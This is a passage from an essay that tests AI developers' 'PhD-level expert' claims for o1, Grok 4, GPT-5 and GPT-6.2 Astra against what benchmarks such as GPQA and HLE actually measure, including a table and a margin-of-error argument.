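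OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, has the heading "A new standard for professional work". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI also said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model in the world for scientists. The company based this claim on the model scoring nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science and setting a new high on the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system.

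This claim is easier to support than "PhD-level expert" because it compares models with each other and both tests consist of scientific tasks. But it is still broader than the tests. For example, a chemist who mainly wants help planning a synthesis has little reason to choose a model for its skill at typing commands.

### Three claims, step by step

The table takes the three claims about expertise through the four steps from answers to a decision.

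| Claim | Scoring | Generalisation | Extrapolation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 is more accurate than PhD holders on GPQA (OpenAI) | Supported | Strong in physics, doubtful in chemistry and biology | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Grok 4 is better than PhD level on academic questions in every subject (Musk) | Supported, but with no human score on HLE | Unsupported for "every subject" | Not claimed | Not claimed |
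| GPT-5 is a PhD-level expert in anything, on demand (Altman) | Supported for three sciences | Unsupported for "anything" | Partly tested, but unsupported for "anything" | Implied, but unsupported |

No result on HLE could support Musk's claim about "every subject, no exceptions", even if PhD holders in each subject had taken the exam too. HLE has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, or fewer than 25 per subject on average, and many subjects have even fewer because mathematics takes up so much of the exam. With 25 questions, a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

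Altman's claim depends on all four steps. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, so it cannot measure expertise in law or history. The internal test of professional tasks provided some evidence for extrapolation, but those tasks were well defined. Two months after the launch, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of projects to a standard that a client would accept. As for use, "on demand" suggests that people can rely on the model whenever they would consult an expert. Supporting that would require evidence about how often they notice its mistakes.

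If Altman had claimed only what the GPQA score supports, he would have said that GPT-5 pro correctly answers about 88% of a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This is still an impressive result, since GPT-4o scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond a year earlier. OpenAI could have added that GPT-5's work was at least as good as an expert's about half the time on well-defined tasks from over 40 occupations.

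### Whether "PhD-level" only describes the questions

Developers could reply that "PhD-level" is shorthand for the difficulty of the questions a model can answer. Some writers use it this way. The article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes HLE as "PhD-level questions", which is roughly right, although HLE includes some trivia. OpenAI's phrase about o1, "PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark", also refers to a test.

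Altman's words are hard to read that way, because he compared GPT-5 with people, a high school student and a college student, and called it an expert. OpenAI's announcement also likened the model to a helpful friend with "PhD-level intelligence". A better defence is that Altman was describing how a conversation with GPT-5 feels, not reporting a measurement. But listeners had just heard about record test scores, and few would have made that distinction.

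Published reactions suggest that people took the phrase as a claim about the model. The BBC wrote of "PhD-level" abilities in coding and writing, which GPQA does not test. PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI at IBM, rejected Altman's comparison in IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*: "It does not." Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". These are only a few reactions, and a survey could establish how most readers understand the phrase.

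The term "PhD-level" makes the misunderstanding more likely because universities award PhDs for original research, which GPQA and HLE don't test. Saying that a model "answers PhD-level questions" is more accurate than saying it "is a PhD-level expert", and hardly longer.
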